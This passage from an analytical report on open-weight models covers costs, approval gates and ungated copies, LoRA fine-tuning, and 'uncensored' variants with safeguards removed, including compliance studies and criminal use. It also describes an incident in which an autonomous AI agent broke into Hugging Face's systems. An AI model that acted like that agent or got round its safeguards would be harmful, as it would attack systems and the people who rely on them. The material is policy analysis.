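Most companies are less far along. Scott Likens of the consulting firm PwC told IT Brew that clients often ask about open-weight models, but that he does not yet see them used at scale. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, called the growth in business spending on them "marginal but meaningful". The software company Smartsheet mostly uses Anthropic and Amazon models despite their higher cost, because it wants to bring products to market quickly. Its chief executive expects to look for savings once volume grows. Companies also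 have to choose and test a model and decide how to host it before they save anything, and comparisons of token prices leave out these initial costs.

### Why users leave savings unclaimed

It is odd that anyone pays more for a closed model when hosted open models of similar quality are so much cheaper. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied this using data from the routing service OpenRouter. Closed models accounted for 80 per cent of tokens on average and over 95 per cent of revenue. Open models cost about 84 per cent less, weighted by use, and usually caught up with the best closed models on benchmarks within three to six months.

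Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which users chose a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. Moving all of that use to the open models would have saved $104 to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. Their preferred estimate for the whole market is $24.8 billion, with a range of $20.1 to $48.3 billion. That figure extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1 per cent of the market and whose users can switch models more easily than most.

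Users may have good reasons to stay with a closed model. Nagle and Yue mention switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not measure how much each matters. Benchmarks can also miss differences that users notice in their own work. The $24.8 billion therefore includes the value users get from things other than price and test scores, and only some of it is waste. The study excludes local running and fine-tuned variants, so none of the figure depends on them.

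Open models' share of use has grown quickly since then. They handled 58 per cent of American use on OpenRouter in August 2026, up from 10 per cent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports a rise from 7 to 56 per cent between December and August on a similar service run by Vercel. These figures are shares of tokens, not spending. If open tokens still cost a sixth as much as closed ones, the average in Nagle and Yue's data, 56 per cent of tokens would make up only about 18 per cent of spending. That fits better with the modest growth Kharazian sees in what businesses pay.

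### Privacy, offline use and stable prices

Some users have reasons other than cost to run a model locally, and the break-even calculation can show how much extra they would pay to do so. The department that uses 900 million tokens a month would pay $14 a month more for a new card than for a host, a small price for keeping its data in the building. The single user would pay $310 a month more for the same privacy, unless they already owned the card.

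AT&T treats control over its data as non-negotiable. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told IT Brew that regulated industries such as finance and health care are among the most interested in open models, because they often need to keep data on their own machines. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, say that they do not train on business customers' data, but some companies want more than a promise. A model run locally also works without an internet connection, unlike an API. How much that matters depends on where someone works and how serious an interruption would be.

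Token prices can also change. GPT-5 nano cost $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens in January 2026, while GPT-5.4-nano cost $0.20 and $1.25 in June. A customer who used equal numbers of input and output tokens would have paid about three times as much after moving to the newer model. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own graphics card avoids such increases, although hardware prices have also risen steeply for anyone buying a card in 2026. A company that only wants to avoid depending on one supplier can use a hosted open model, since other hosts can run the same model.

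A local user also gives up some flexibility. An API customer can switch to a larger model the next day, handle a sudden rise in demand and stop paying when the work ends. A local user is limited to models that fit on their graphics card, and the card costs the same whether or not anyone uses it.

Someone also has to check the file. A host can spread the cost of that work over all its customers, but a person who downloads a variant has to do the work alone. At $50 an hour, one hour of checking costs as much as about 147 million tokens from the hosted 27-billion-parameter model. A home user can skip the check, but then bears the risk that something is wrong with the file.

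## Why do approval gates send users to copies?

Some users have a computer that can run the original model, but it is gated, so they have to ask the developer for access first. The request takes time and requires personal details, and the developer may turn it down. These users can download an ungated copy immediately, without making a request.

### How a gate works

Developers of gated models can require any other information on the request form besides a username and email address. An example from Hugging Face has fields for company, country, date and purpose, and a checkbox for promising non-commercial use. Developers who choose manual approval can still use a script to accept or reject requests.

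The developer can download a list of everyone who requested access, with names, email addresses and dates, and can withdraw anyone's access later without notice. Approval covers one person's account, not a whole organization, so a team of twenty has to send twenty requests. Developers with an enterprise subscription can reduce repeat requests for related models by grouping them in a collection. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, one approval can open every model in the collection, including those the developer adds later.

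A script that downloads a gated model also needs an access token, a secret string that identifies the user's account. The user creates the token in the site's settings and passes it to the script. The Dell Enterprise Hub documentation tells customers to supply one whenever they start a server that fetches weights from Hugging Face, partly to avoid download limits, so many professional users have a token anyway. Tokens are less practical on a public web page, where visitors could read them. For this reason, Hugging Face's *Accessing Private/Gated Models* says that gated models are supported only in code that runs on a server. Someone who wants to run a small model in a visitor's browser therefore needs an ungated copy or has to host the files separately.

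The developer decides who gets access to a gated model. A reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* explains that Hugging Face does not normally intervene. Meta had approved the user in that thread on its own site but refused them on Hugging Face. Shao describes a similar problem in *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, where Meta's approval on one site had not opened the files on the other. The reply to Shao suggests that the two approvals are independent, so a user may have to apply to Meta twice for the same model.

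### What a request costs

If approval is automatic, the user spends only a few minutes on the form, once per model. At the $50 an hour used earlier for upkeep, five minutes of the user's time is worth about $4.

Manual approval is harder to plan for. Intel's guide leads users to expect an answer within one working day, but some wait much longer. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes one person who usually got permission from Meta in under two hours but was still waiting for Llama 4 after three days. Another had heard nothing four days after leaving a comment. Such delays can be a bigger problem for a company than for a hobbyist, who can do something else in the meantime, because the company may be unable to start a project without the model.

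Gates can also break automated set-ups. In *Hugging Face Gated Community*, a forum user's Llama 3.2 3B server crashed at startup while fetching a settings file, because Meta had rejected the user's access request. Even approved users can be blocked. In *API Access Issue for Gated Model "darkbert-base-cased" Despite Approved Access*, a user could download the model in a browser, but a script got a "not found" error. The script's access token passed an identity check, and the user suspected that the site had not applied the approval to it. Developers can also withdraw access at any time, so a server that downloads a gated model each time it starts could fail after months of normal use.

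A refusal often comes without an explanation. Meta twice turned down an applicant at an American university who wanted Llama 3.3, according to *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected*. Its emails referred to Llama 2, which the applicant had not asked for after the first refusal. Hugging Face lets a model's developer give a reason of up to 200 characters when rejecting someone through its programming interface, but does not require one. A rejected user can apply again only if the model's developer resets the request.

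These Llama models date from 2023 and 2024, but people still have the same problem with Meta's newer releases. In July 2026, liangzi001 reported an unexplained refusal for SAM 3.1, a Meta model that picks out objects in images and video, in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*. The site would not accept a corrected application, so the user posted a job title, a country, a surname and links to a project in a public thread, hoping that someone at Meta would look again. A month later, hallowheart named a university and a research purpose in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, also hoping for another review. Applicants who gave the developer a few details privately can thus end up posting more of them in public.

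### How common the problem is

Liu and colleagues offer the best available count of complaints about access. Access permission was the most frequent topic in their sample of 662 discussion threads about language models on Hugging Face, with 85 mentions. The researchers started with models that ranked high on the site for likes, downloads or recent attention, and kept 38 language models with at least 50 threads each. Of these, 21 were general models and 17 were multimodal models, which also handle images, audio or video. The researchers drew 331 threads at random from each group, and two annotators gave each thread one or more of 58 topic labels.

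| Topic | General models | Multimodal models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access permission | 69 | 16 | 85 |
| Requests for a citation identifier (DOI) | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Licensing | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| All access and licensing | 113 | 24 | 137 |
| Quality of the output | 7 | 46 | 53 |
| Graphics card and memory use | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| Quantization | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| All topic labels | 399 | 382 | 781 |

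Access permission accounts for 17 per cent of the labels for general models and 4 per cent for multimodal ones. Access and licensing together make up 28 per cent for general models, but that figure overstates the effect of gates. More than a third of the labels in that group are requests for a DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers use to cite a model.

The gap between the two groups probably comes more from Llama than from anything about multimodal models. Most of the threads about access concern Llama, which supplied seven of the 21 general models but only two of the 17 multimodal ones. However, several users also reported "access denied" errors with a model from the French company Mistral, so the problem is not confined to Meta.

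Sampling equal numbers of general and multimodal threads also gives the multimodal models too much weight, because the researchers had nearly twice as many general threads to draw from. Correcting for this raises the share of threads about access from 13 to about 15 per cent.

These figures don't measure what share of all users have trouble with gates. The researchers looked at the models' own pages, which are the obvious place for people who cannot get a gated model to complain. A user whose laptop has too little memory for the original may go straight to a republisher's page and never appear in the sample. The table therefore doesn't establish that permission is a bigger obstacle than memory. The minimum of 50 threads may also favour gated models, since every public request for access adds a thread.

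Other features of the study would lead it to undercount problems with access. The researchers dropped posts of fewer than ten words, which would exclude a bare "please grant me access". They also could not count users who saw the form, left and downloaded a copy without posting. The study still shows that access is a frequent complaint on the pages of popular models, and that unexplained decisions and unpredictable waits annoy people most.

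### Where refused users go

Forum replies often send these users to a copy. The person whose Llama 3.2 server crashed was told, "Try unsloth's ungated models". When another user, Ricardo, asked how to appeal after being refused access to Llama 2, the reply also recommended Unsloth and said the content was "basically the same", but nobody in the exchange mentioned checking this.

The person who replied in *Hugging Face Gated Community* had used Unsloth's uploads from the start because getting permission was too much trouble. A gate can therefore lead people to use copies without ever applying, even when the developer would have accepted them. These people don't appear in the developer's list of requests, so the developer can't easily tell how many there are.

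An unchanged or compressed copy is only one of the alternatives. Someone also suggested that the university developer use Mistral or Qwen 2.5, which would mean Meta losing the user to a competitor. A third option is to get the official weights directly from Meta, which can take more work. Another person in that thread had done this, but the weights came in a different format and the tool for converting them seemed to be out of date. For someone whose software already expects Llama in the usual format, an ungated copy requires the fewest changes, often just a different account name in one line of code.

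These threads show that the workaround is well known and easy, but not how many people use it. Frequent helpers on a forum may also give the same answer many times. According to two replies, Meta turns down applicants from the European Union, but that cannot be the whole explanation for the refusals, because the threads also include refused applicants from Singapore and the United States.

### When a licence allows a copy

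The licence determines whether a republisher may upload an ungated copy. Under Apache 2.0, anyone may pass on the files, changed or unchanged, as long as they include the licence, keep the existing notices and say which files they changed.

A gate on an Apache-licensed model is rather odd, as the user kno10 pointed out to the makers of EuroLLM, a European family of language models. In *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2*, kno10 noted that anybody could download the model and upload it again without the gate. They said they had considered doing so, and warned that it would distort the developers' download statistics. The only person who replied blamed EU regulations, which they said nobody seems to understand, and said that people play it safe.

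Meta's licence for Llama 4 also allows redistribution, but with more conditions. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public documents about the model, lists these:

- The republisher must include a copy of the agreement and display "Built with Llama" prominently.
- A notice file must keep Meta's attribution text.
- If someone uses Llama to make another AI model and distributes it, the new model's name must begin with "Llama".
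- A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the version needs a separate licence.

Most republishers can meet these terms in a few minutes by adding text files and choosing a suitable name. The terms keep Meta's name on the copies but do not require republishers to gate them.

The EU restriction is a more serious obstacle. The licence does not grant rights in Llama 4's multimodal models to people who live in the EU or companies based mainly there, although they may use products that contain such a model. Both Llama 4 models that Meta has released are multimodal. A German company that downloads an ungated copy therefore gets a working file but no permission from Meta to use it, and that legal risk may matter far more than a few days of waiting. A republisher in the EU likewise has no right to distribute the model.

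Hugging Face has a setting that blocks EU users from a gated model. A change record on the site shows that the makers of Hunyuan3D-2, which generates 3D objects, added it to their page. The setting uses IP addresses, which indicate where users are connecting from, but Llama 4's licence depends on where a person lives or a company has its main office. Enforcing such a licence with this setting would wrongly block an American visiting Paris and let through an employee of a French company working in New York. The setting would also have no effect on a copy in someone else's repository.

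### Why developers use gates

Since copies are so easy to make, developers need other reasons to keep a gate. Apertus 1.5, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2026, is a good example because its developers publish their training data and code as well as the weights and have no commercial secret to protect. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that the models are gated despite their Apache 2.0 licence. The gate records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses, and lets the developers send updates to the people who run the model.

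Developers keep a record of consent partly out of legal caution. Xu and colleagues describe their documents and release practices but do not claim that these are legally sufficient. If someone misuses the model, the developers can at least show that they set rules and that the people who used the official download accepted them. Keeping the record takes them little work, because Hugging Face runs the form and stores the answers.

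Developers also have fewer ways to enforce their rules once people can download a model. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) examined the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main model, and found 127 different restrictions. Such policies typically allow a developer to punish violations by limiting a user's queries or banning the account. This works for an API, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot see the queries and has no account to close. An approval gate at least gives the developer the user's name and email address, though these are less useful than control over queries and accounts.

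Klyman also warns that such policies are hard to enforce, that developers rarely explain how they enforce them, and that strict enforcement can shut out researchers. The threads about Llama fit this description. One refused applicant had given Meta only a name and an affiliation, and suspected that the problem was either the name or the words "independent researcher". A company that screens thousands of strangers on so little information is bound to make mistakes, and not explaining them saves staff time.

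Developers also gate models to learn who uses them. A course guide from the University of Virginia describes Llama's gate as Meta's way of tracking use and making sure people comply with the licence. Hugging Face also mentions developers who charge for access, and others who let a small group try an early research model before its wider release.

### After the first ungated copy

A gate can keep a model within a group only if nobody in the group uploads it elsewhere. Suppose each approved user has a one in 10,000 chance of uploading it, independently of the others. With 100 users, the probability that nobody uploads a copy is 0.9999 to the power of 100, or 99 per cent. With 50,000 users, it falls to 0.7 per cent. Gates are therefore reasonable for small private tests, especially if the terms forbid redistribution, but they cannot contain a popular model whose licence allows redistribution.

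Once a copy is public, manual approval excludes only people who don't know about the copy or choose not to use it, probably including cautious companies and people who take the licence seriously. Someone who plans to misuse the model has more reason than most to avoid giving a name, and loses nothing by using the copy. The gate may still deter a few casual users, but searching the same site for the model's name can be enough to find an ungated copy.

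Copies undermine a gate less when approval is automatic, because the developer never meant to exclude anyone. Apertus's developers still get a record of everyone who uses the official page. But someone who downloads an ungated copy skips the step that records agreement to the acceptable-use policy, even if the copy includes the Apache licence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can remove the model's safety behaviour, and the people who make or run variants that refuse fewer requests may not be in the developers' record either.

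The gaps in the list also make it harder to tell users about faults that need fixing. Before Apertus 1.5 came out, an outside tester found a faulty setting in the 70-billion-parameter model that let it invent the results of tools it had called, and the developers corrected the setting. If a similar fault turned up now, they could write to everyone who had passed through the gate, but users of a copy would have to hear about it from the republisher or the news.

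An approval gate gives the developer a partial record and some legal cover. The republisher gains an audience by offering the developer's model without the form. Users who switch to the copy save anywhere from a few minutes to several days, but they can no longer assume that the file is the one the developer published. They bear most of that risk, although the developer's decision to use a gate helped create it.

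Download figures suggest that re-uploads can reach a large audience. NousResearch's *Meta-Llama-3-8B*, a re-upload of a model that Meta released in April 2024, had 251,431 downloads in a month, according to its page in late August 2026. The page reproduces Meta's description, names Meta's licence and includes Meta's sample code. That code still points to the official repository, so users who copy it can end up back at the approval gate.

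This figure alone doesn't measure the gate's effect. Some of the downloads probably come from automated tests, and some from old tutorials or programs that name this repository. Others may come from people who could have had Meta's version but found this one first. Comparing the figure with Meta's own download count would not separate these causes either.

A better test would compare downloads before and after developers added or removed a gate on a released model. If removing the gate raised downloads of the original while downloads of unchanged copies fell, the shift would roughly measure how many people had used the copies to avoid the form. Quantized copies would need a separate comparison, because many of their users would still lack the memory for the original. Hugging Face could also use its own logs to count the logged-in users who open a gated page, leave without access and download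 a copy of the same model within a day.

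## What do fine-tuned copies offer that the original does not?

People choose a fine-tune because they want a model that differs from the original, for example one that knows a specialist field, writes in a particular style or declines fewer requests. An ungated copy, by contrast, gives them the same model without an access form to fill in. Users could fine-tune the original themselves, but that takes suitable data, some skill and computing time, all of which somebody else has already supplied for a ready-made fine-tune.

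Most of this training requires open weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compared 258 papers that used open models in ways that need the weights with 137 papers that used closed models. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, but with limited control over the training. Starting from open weights also avoids the cost of pretraining, the long first stage in which a developer trains a model on a huge amount of text.

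### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only the pairs of small tables described in the first section. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the changes a model needs for a new task are fairly simple. If a table of weights W has m rows and n columns, the first small table, B, has m rows and r columns, and the second, A, has r rows and n columns:

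new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

trained numbers = r × (m + n), in place of m × n

The rank, r, limits how complicated the change can be, and the constant α sets its strength. Suppose r and α are both 1, B is the column (0.1, 0, −0.2) and A is the row (1, 2, 0). Multiplying them gives this change to a table with three rows and three columns:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
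| −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

Every row is a multiple of A, so a rank-1 change can respond to only one pattern in the layer's input. A rank-2 change can respond to two, and so on. In this small table, rank-1 LoRA trains six numbers instead of nine, but the reduction grows with the size of the table.

The largest model that Hu and colleagues adapted was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. One of its attention tables has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or 151 million numbers. At rank 4, LoRA trains 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 numbers, about 1/1,500 as many. The researchers adapted two such tables in each of the model's 96 layers, for a total of 18.9 million trained numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up about 38 MB, close to the 35 MB the paper reports, while the full model takes up 350 GB.

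An adapter this small is easy to store and share. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 GB if they share one copy of the original, against 35,000 GB as complete models. Training also needs less memory, falling from 1,200 GB to 350 GB for GPT-3, because the software keeps extra working data only for the numbers it trains. Training time fell by only about a quarter, since every example still has to pass through the whole model.

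Training so few numbers did not make the results worse. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model called DeBERTa XXL averaged 91.1 after full fine-tuning and 91.3 with LoRA, which trained 4.7 million numbers. Some of the figures for full fine-tuning come from other teams' papers, so the 0.2-point difference is not meaningful. People now often use ranks higher than 4, and *PLoRA* (2025) gives 8 to 128 as the usual range to try. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that means training between 0.4 and 6.3 per cent as many numbers as the table holds.

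### The cost of a small fine-tune

Suppose someone uses LoRA to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 6 million tokens. LoRA training takes roughly four calculations per parameter for each token, or 192 quadrillion calculations. A rented data-centre card performing 100 trillion calculations per second would finish in 32 minutes. Renting it would cost between $1.50 and $3 at the hourly rates of $2.82 to $5.64 given in the section on costs.

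The first attempt may not work well, and *PLoRA* lists four settings to adjust, including the rank and the size of each training step. Twenty attempts would still cost only $30 to $60. The examples cost far more. If a specialist needs three minutes to write or check each one, 2,000 examples take 100 hours, or $5,000 at the $50 an hour used earlier.

These estimates are rough, but even if computing cost ten times more, the data would still be the larger expense. A ready-made fine-tune therefore mainly saves users from preparing data and learning how to train a model. If the publisher also releases the training examples, a skilled user can repeat the training for the price of renting computing hardware for a few hours, and will know what went into the result. Otherwise, using the published fine-tune is the only cheap way to benefit from those examples.

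### Specialised models and larger general ones

Specialist fields are good candidates for fine-tuning because they have their own vocabulary and document formats. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used LoRA at rank 8 to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write medical notes, training less than 1 per cent as many weights as the model has. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) used the same method for industrial 3D printing.

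Users save the most if a small specialised model can replace a large general one, because the small model needs less memory. The GLUE results give some idea of when this might work. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models of three sizes for each task, so their results show how much size still matters after fine-tuning.

| Task | RoBERTa base (125 million parameters) | RoBERTa large (355 million) | DeBERTa XXL (1.5 billion) |
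|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 95.1 | 96.2 | 96.9 |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 93.3 | 94.9 | 96.0 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 86.6 | 87.4 | 94.9 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 63.4 | 68.2 | 72.4 |
| Average of eight tasks | 87.2 | 89.0 | 91.3 |

The smallest model comes within two points of DeBERTa, a model twelve times its size, on film reviews, but is eight points behind on deciding whether one statement follows from another. DeBERTa also has a newer design, so size may not explain the whole gap. Still, a small specialised model looks like a good substitute for simple sorting tasks and a poorer one for tasks that require reasoning.

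A small fine-tuned model can more easily match a large general model that has not been fine-tuned itself. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-3 does much better after fine-tuning than with only a few examples in the prompt, so a small fine-tuned model could match the prompted version on a narrow task. But this is weak evidence about a chat model that someone downloads in 2026, because the models tested are old and most of the tests involve choosing a label instead of writing an answer.

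General models also improve quickly, while a fine-tune keeps most of the limits of the model it started from. The medical model above builds on Llama 2, which was released in 2023. An improvement like the one Qwen claims for Qwen3.6-27B over its much larger predecessor could easily outweigh the benefit of specialised training on an older model. A fine-tune that beats the model it started from may still do worse than a current general model, so users should compare the two on their actual task.

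### Demand for fewer refusals

Some users want a model that refuses fewer requests, so they choose copies from which someone has removed safeguards, often labelled "uncensored". WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, mentions complaints that chatbots refuse innocuous requests, as well as people who use altered models to write pornography. According to the report, Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered with one recent method, compared with about 600 in 2024.

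*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is the most detailed survey of these variants. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions that suggest weaker safeguards and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million tracked downloads by September 2025. For comparison, one official model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million by itself. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes models that write fiction and still have their safeguards. The search would miss altered models with uninformative names, and download figures were unavailable for about a tenth of the repositories.

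Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. One unaltered model, a DeepSeek version of Qwen, complied with 39 per cent, and the other four averaged about 14 per cent. In the harmful instructions category, which includes fraud, compliance rose from almost zero among unaltered models to over 75 per cent among altered ones. Larger altered models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

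The labels are fairly reliable. GPT-5 sorted the replies, and it agreed with Sokhansanj on whether a model had complied in 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300. He chose the 20 altered models to cover different families and favoured large, recent ones, so 80 per cent is not an average for everything people download. Some of the 20 were not made from any of the five unaltered models, so part of the gap may come from differences between families.

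The requests labeled "unsafe" vary widely. More than a dozen test compliance with Chinese rules, including one for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many users outside China would see nothing wrong with a model writing such a poem. A compliant reply can also be wrong or useless, so the results measure whether a model answers but provide little evidence of how much its answers would help someone cause harm.

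### Who supplies these variants, and in what form

Hosting companies rarely offer altered models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter. Using a hosted open model is usually cheaper than buying a new graphics card, but only if a host offers the model the user wants. Someone who wants fewer refusals will often have to run a file from a stranger, even if they would rather pay a host.

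A few accounts supply most of the files:

| Group | Share of repositories | Share of tracked downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Largest account | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| Top five accounts | – | 60.6% |
| Top 20 accounts | 54% | 85.8% |
| Repositories labelled as quantized | 47.5% | 10.1% |

At least 53.5 per cent of the repositories contain GGUF files, yet Sokhansanj found that full-precision and 16-bit models were the most downloaded. One reason could be that the most common altered model is small enough to run without quantization. Its 8.1 billion parameters take up about 16 GB at 16 bits, which fits on a 24 GB card. Sokhansanj also suggests that people who make further variants prefer to start from uncompressed weights.

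The 10.1 per cent is probably too low, though. Sokhansanj inferred precision from names, tags and settings, and counted repositories without a clear label as full precision. The largest account alone has more than twice that share of downloads, and all seven of its models in the compliance test are GGUF copies with no bit level in their names. If he counted many of this account's files as full precision, quantized copies could make up a much larger share of the downloads.

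### A defender's need for a model that answers

Security work often involves material that looks like an attack. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company wanted to reconstruct what had happened from a log of over 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent the log to closed models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

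Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or other attack data left the company's systems. This case is good evidence that a legitimate user can need a model that refuses fewer requests than the leading closed models.

Hugging Face's disclosure is weaker evidence for the value of variants. It names Z.ai's own repository and mentions neither quantization nor any change to the safeguards. Nvidia (2026) had published a 4-bit copy three weeks earlier, but nothing in the disclosure suggests that Hugging Face used it. The original open model complied with enough requests for the job, so running it locally solved the problem without a reduced-refusal copy.

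Providers can also meet this need without dropping their safeguards for everyone. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Such a programme helps a well-known company more than an independent researcher, and approval takes time that a company under attack may not have. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

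Models without safeguards have other legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help catch criminals and support security research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, said police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Both describe plausible uses, but neither gives figures on how often people use altered models this way.

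### Criminal use

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for models without safeguards in online services and on criminal forums. They checked 188 web applications from seven directories of AI tools and found 52 that ran on such models. They also found 229 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums. The services offered sexual role-play, some of it involving children, as well as malicious code and help with hacking. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

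These numbers show that criminal use exists, but not how common it is. The 52 applications include services for adult role-play and uncensored chat, which are legal in many places. Lin and colleagues also define their models broadly. Their total of 11,598 includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original base model with over 19 million downloads that never had safeguards to remove. Their total is therefore not comparable with Sokhansanj's.

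Other evidence is anecdotal. WYSU reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and that a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get a model to help with scam calls. People on such forums may exaggerate, and others may not mention their misuse at all. Nobody can check what happens on a criminal's own computer, so few reported cases don't show that misuse is rare.

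### What the original developer loses

The developer of a downloaded model cannot see users' queries or ban anyone. Miller and colleagues point out that no other outside organization can limit or oversee use either, unless the user runs the model on someone else's infrastructure. The developer may learn about misuse only when a victim, a journalist or the police report it.

The developer also cannot correct the copies, whereas the provider of a closed model can replace a faulty version for everyone at once. If Google or Alibaba releases a version with better safeguards, existing variants do not change. A republisher can rebuild a variant from the new version, as with the chat-template fixes described earlier, but someone who deliberately removed the safeguards has no reason to restore them.

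Withdrawing a model is just as hard. Lin and colleagues found that 33 per cent of the models they identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms. Five accounts served 60.6 per cent of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data, so Hugging Face could probably interrupt much of the supply by closing a handful of accounts. But users would still have the copies they had downloaded and could upload them again under other names. Licences offer little protection in practice. At least a quarter of the open models behind the applications Lin and colleagues found were being used in breach of their licences.

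Users also benefit from the developer's lack of control over downloaded models. Miller and colleagues note that when providers retire old versions of closed models, other researchers can no longer repeat experiments that depended on them. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as its owner keeps the file. If developers regained the power to correct or withdraw these models, users would be less certain that their copies would stay the same.

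### How much risk do altered copies add?

People disagree about whether altered copies make serious harm more likely or mainly give criminals another way to do what they could already do. Estimating the added risk requires comparing each copy with the next best option. Suppose 1,000 people use an altered model to try to write a convincing scam message, and 950 succeed. If 900 would have succeeded with a search engine or a closed chatbot, the model has added 50 successes. Counts of downloads or criminal users can therefore greatly overstate the added harm.

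Those who think the added risk is small can point out that users can already get past a closed chatbot's refusals with cleverly worded prompts. WYSU reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their safeguards. The developer of a program that removes safeguards told NPR that an AI model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine. Removing refusals also does not teach a model anything new, so if the original cannot plan a sophisticated attack, the altered copy probably can't either.

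The July attack on Hugging Face partly fits this view. According to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*, OpenAI traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it was running with lowered safety requirements in an internal test. Because these were closed models inside a laboratory, no access control or rule for open-weight models would have prevented the attack.

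The opposing argument is that reliability and privacy matter as much as information. Someone trying to trick a closed chatbot may need several attempts, leaves a record with the provider and can lose the account. An altered model answers most requests at the first attempt and keeps no record outside the user's computer. Hunter worries more about encouragement than about facts. Unlike a search engine, the altered models he describes respond enthusiastically to plans for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

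An uncensored model can also complement a more capable model that has safeguards. Sokhansanj cites a team that showed how ransomware could be developed with help from both. If criminals can combine them, testing each one separately will underestimate what the uncensored model adds.

Open-weight models are also close to the best closed models in ability. WYSU cites the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which put them less than a year behind. If that continues, a dangerous ability that closed models have now could reach an altered copy within about a year. The delay still has some value, particularly in computer security, where defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses first.

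That only works if defenders can get help from closed models. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". An alliance of Nvidia and 36 other companies argues that open models are essential to defence. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, says strict safeguards give open models a competitive opening, but he wants providers to control who gets which abilities rather than abandon safety. Both positions fit the Hugging Face case, where an open model helped immediately and OpenAI gave special access later.

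Sokhansanj's results do not settle the dispute, because he measured whether models comply, not what people achieve with the answers. The added risk probably also varies by task. A criminal writing a simple scam message has many substitutes for an altered model, so the model may add little. For a complex task that requires hours of technical guidance, search results and a chatbot that often refuses are much poorer substitutes, and the added risk could grow as open models improve.

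Developers can reduce one part of the risk before they release a model by filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data. Early research that WYSU describes found that this makes a model less likely to give harmful answers. Filtering could withstand later tampering better than refusals do, because removing a safeguard does not restore knowledge that the model never had. But some of that knowledge is useful in medicine and research, so filtering can make the original worse for legitimate users. The developer pays for the filtering and may lose some of those users, while most of the benefit goes to people who have never downloaded the model.

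## What risks does a user take on by running a stranger's copy?

Users see the benefits of a copy as soon as they run it, because the model fits on their graphics card or they have avoided a form and a wait of several days. A tampered file can offer the same benefits and still answer normally, so a user whose passwords are stolen a month later may never suspect the model. A copy can also harm people who had no say in choosing it. If it puts security holes into the code it writes, the people who use the finished program are at risk.

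### Why few users check

Skipping the check is usually sensible for an individual user. Suppose an infection would cost the user $5,000 in money and lost time, and an hour of checking, again valued at $50, would catch every bad file. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one download in 100 is harmful.

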